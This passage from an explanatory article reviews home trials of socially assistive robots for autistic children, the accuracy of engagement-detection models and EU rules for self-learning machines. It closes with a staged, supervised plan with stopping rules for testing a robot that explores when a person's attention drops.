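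Li and colleagues note that firm conclusions require tests with people who have complete paralysis of the legs. Their feedback may be less reliable, because someone who can't feel a strap rubbing their leg might rate a gait as good while the strap was injuring them. Comfort ratings would therefore have to be combined with pressure sensors and skin checks.

### Learning in the homes of autistic children

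Some of the longest home trials of assistive robots have involved autistic children. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial that placed a small robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for an average of 41 days. The children played ten kinds of maths game on a tablet, and Kiwi learned which of five difficulty levels suited each child in each game. For a game at level 4, the robot gained 4 points if the child made no more than five mistakes and lost 4 points otherwise.

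The difficulty settings needed more than 100 games to begin to settle. At about 13 games a session, that took around ten sessions, and the average child completed only 14 sessions. The robot had 50 combinations of game and level to evaluate, so even 132 games gave it fewer than three tries per combination. Its choice of how much help to give settled faster, after 25 to 50 mistakes or requests for help.

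This slow learning may have been hardest on the children who struggled most. Among the seven with usable video, those who ended up at lower levels were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues think this was because these children had to play many games that were too hard before the robot adapted. The children might also have been less interested in maths games at any level. Either way, a designer could avoid much of the problem by starting every child at an easy level and raising it as the child succeeds.

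Scores on standard maths tests rose by about seven points on average. The trial had no control group, and all the children were also receiving full-time education and therapy, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the robot.

Engagement may also be the wrong target. The title of *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026), a study of autistic children with a consumer social robot at home, distinguishes engaging with a robot from carrying something over to other situations. A robot that explored until it had a child's attention could therefore meet its target without helping the child.

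### Reading engagement from faces and voices

Any trigger based on attention also has to measure attention correctly. In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) trained models on video, sound and game results from seven children in the Kiwi trial. Given one engaged and one disengaged moment, the models identified the engaged one about 90% of the time. But models trained on other children detected only 61% of disengaged moments, and models trained on a child's own early sessions detected 45%.

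They also tested a possible trigger on the recordings. It fired when the estimated probability of engagement averaged less than 0.35 over three seconds. The trigger caught 73% of lapses longer than 9.5 seconds and 5% of those shorter than 2.5 seconds. It also fired in 15% of the stretches when the child was engaged.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of alarms that would be false. Engaged and disengaged stretches alternate, so there are about equally many of each. A quarter of the lapses were long, a quarter were short, and half were in between. If the trigger caught between 5% and 73% of those in between, then between a fifth and two fifths of all alarms would have come while the child was engaged. A spoken prompt might do little harm then, but a burst of random behaviour could distract a child who was concentrating.

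Even the finding that engagement declined over the month depends on the analysis. Jain and colleagues divided each child's recordings into ten equal parts and found a significant fall. Clabaugh and colleagues compared whole sessions from a slightly different group of seven children and found no trend. A designer should therefore choose a trigger's time scale before looking at the results.

Voices reveal much less about engagement than faces do. *Exploring Speaker-Aware Engagement Modeling for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Shrestha, Dympep and colleagues, 2026) used about 21 hours of recordings from seven children in the same project. Its best models, using sound alone, ranked pairs of moments correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Separating the speakers made no significant difference. The child's voice was the better guide for five children, and the caregiver's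 was better for the other two.

Results also look better when a model is tested on children who were in its training data. For *QAMQOR*, Rakhymbayeva, Tungatarova and colleagues (2026) collected about 47 hours of video from therapy sessions with 34 autistic children, 23 of whom did not speak. Models performed considerably worse on children who weren't in the training data. When models had to distinguish five levels of engagement, the way the researchers divided the data changed the average score by 0.12, while the choice of model changed it by 0.07. A designer who reads that a model is accurate should therefore first check whether it was tested on new children.

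Progress on estimating engagement in general has been uneven. *Engagement Estimation in Human-Robot and Human-Human Interactions across Domain, Age and Culture* (Funk, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the best average score for adult conversations was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement with human raters. For children playing with a robot, the best scores were 0.58 for engagement with the task and 0.46 for social engagement. The adult and child scores use different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable. The child scores also leave out ambiguous moments, because they count only those on which all raters agreed. The children were not selected for autism.

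A system can improve its estimates by asking a person to label some moments. In *Multi-modal Active Learning From Human Data*, Rudovic, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used recordings of autism therapy with a robot to train a model that decides when to ask. A correct estimate earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and a request for a label loses 0.05. To maximize its next reward, the model should ask whenever its estimate has less than a 47.5% chance of being right. The labels it requested greatly improved its estimates for new children. Requesting labels is also a form of exploration, but it interrupts an expert watching a recording, and the child doesn't notice.

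### The missing trial and the coming rules

No published human trial seems to have tested the rule of exploring when attention drops. In H-BRS's *Advanced Topics in AI and Robotics* (2023), a summary of a university lecture on the rule, Mehdi Khamassi mentions only the bandit tests and simulations described earlier.

From 20 January 2027, anyone who wants to sell such a robot in the European Union will have to comply with the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning after sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine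 must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

In a feedback-triggered design, the limits on movement therefore have to hold at the highest exploration rate the trigger can reach, not just at the usual one. The requirement to communicate planned actions is also a reason to use announced trials instead of unexplained random ones.

Stricter rules apply if the part that learns is responsible for safety. For example, if a robot uses a learned estimate of attention to decide whether it is safe to move its arm near someone, an independent body must assess that system before the robot goes on sale. The system must also record data about its safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. If the learned part only chooses among gestures, and a fixed system keeps the arm away from people, the learned part doesn't need this extra assessment.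 Keeping the two separate therefore has a practical benefit as well as a safety benefit.

### A staged test

A designer can test the trigger in four stages and set the conditions for stopping before each one begins.

| Stage | What to test | Continue if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether exploration ends after every kind of fall in feedback | It always returns to normal and never leaves the permitted actions | It stays at its cap, or a forbidden action occurs |
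| Recorded data | How often the trigger would fire, and when | False alarms stay below a set rate for each new person | The signal does little better than guessing for some users |
| Supervised sessions | How people react to exploration | The trigger does better than the usual schedule, with no serious harm | Someone is injured, or too many people end sessions early |
| Home use | Whether the benefit lasts without an expert present | Delayed measures of real benefit improve | A serious incident occurs, or the person's condition gets worse |

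The first stage should include simulated people who don't fit the trigger's assumptions, including some who get tired, some who look away because of a noise, and some who stay unhappy whatever the robot does. If the trigger works only for people whose attention returns when the robot finds the right gesture, it isn't ready for the next stage.

Recordings can show when the trigger would fire, but not how people would respond to actions the robot never took. In the third stage, a trained person should therefore approve each new action before the robot takes it. Robot-assisted therapy provides models for this. *Sequencing Matters* argues for supervised autonomy, in which the robot acts largely by itself but the therapist remains involved. *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* aims to reduce the therapist's work while keeping the therapist in control at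 all times.

With so few participants, each person should have some sessions with the trigger on and some with it off, in random order. People who don't know whether the trigger was on should then rate videos of the sessions. According to *Affective Computing Approaches in Child–Robot Interaction*, a 2026 review, human coding of behaviour is already the most common way to evaluate studies of this kind. Using human raters also avoids judging the trigger by the same signal that controls it.

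Trials need two kinds of stopping rule. The first protects the individual. Before the first session, the designer should agree with the person or their caregivers on what counts as a refusal, such as turning away or pushing the robot. Any such sign ends the exploration at once, and nobody has to explain it. The second protects later participants. For example, the trial could stop if two or more of the first ten people end a session early because of the robot's behaviour. If the true rate of such early endings is 30%, this rule stops the trial 85% of the time. If the rate is only 5%, it stops the trial unnecessarily about 9% of the time.

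*ELLA* (2026) cautiously tested a storytelling robot based on generative AI with ten children at home for eight days. The researchers manually reviewed every story and prepared question beforehand, set up the robot in person, and asked parents to keep a daily diary. Researchers could test a robot that explores in the same way if it chose only from actions that people had already approved.

A home trial of that size still can't rule out rare harm. If the robot made 20 exploratory actions a day, ten homes would produce 1,600 in eight days. If none caused a serious incident, the designer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 530 actions. The designer therefore has to take actions that could cause serious injury off the list before the first stage, and the robot should need a new supervised test before it adds any action to the list at home.
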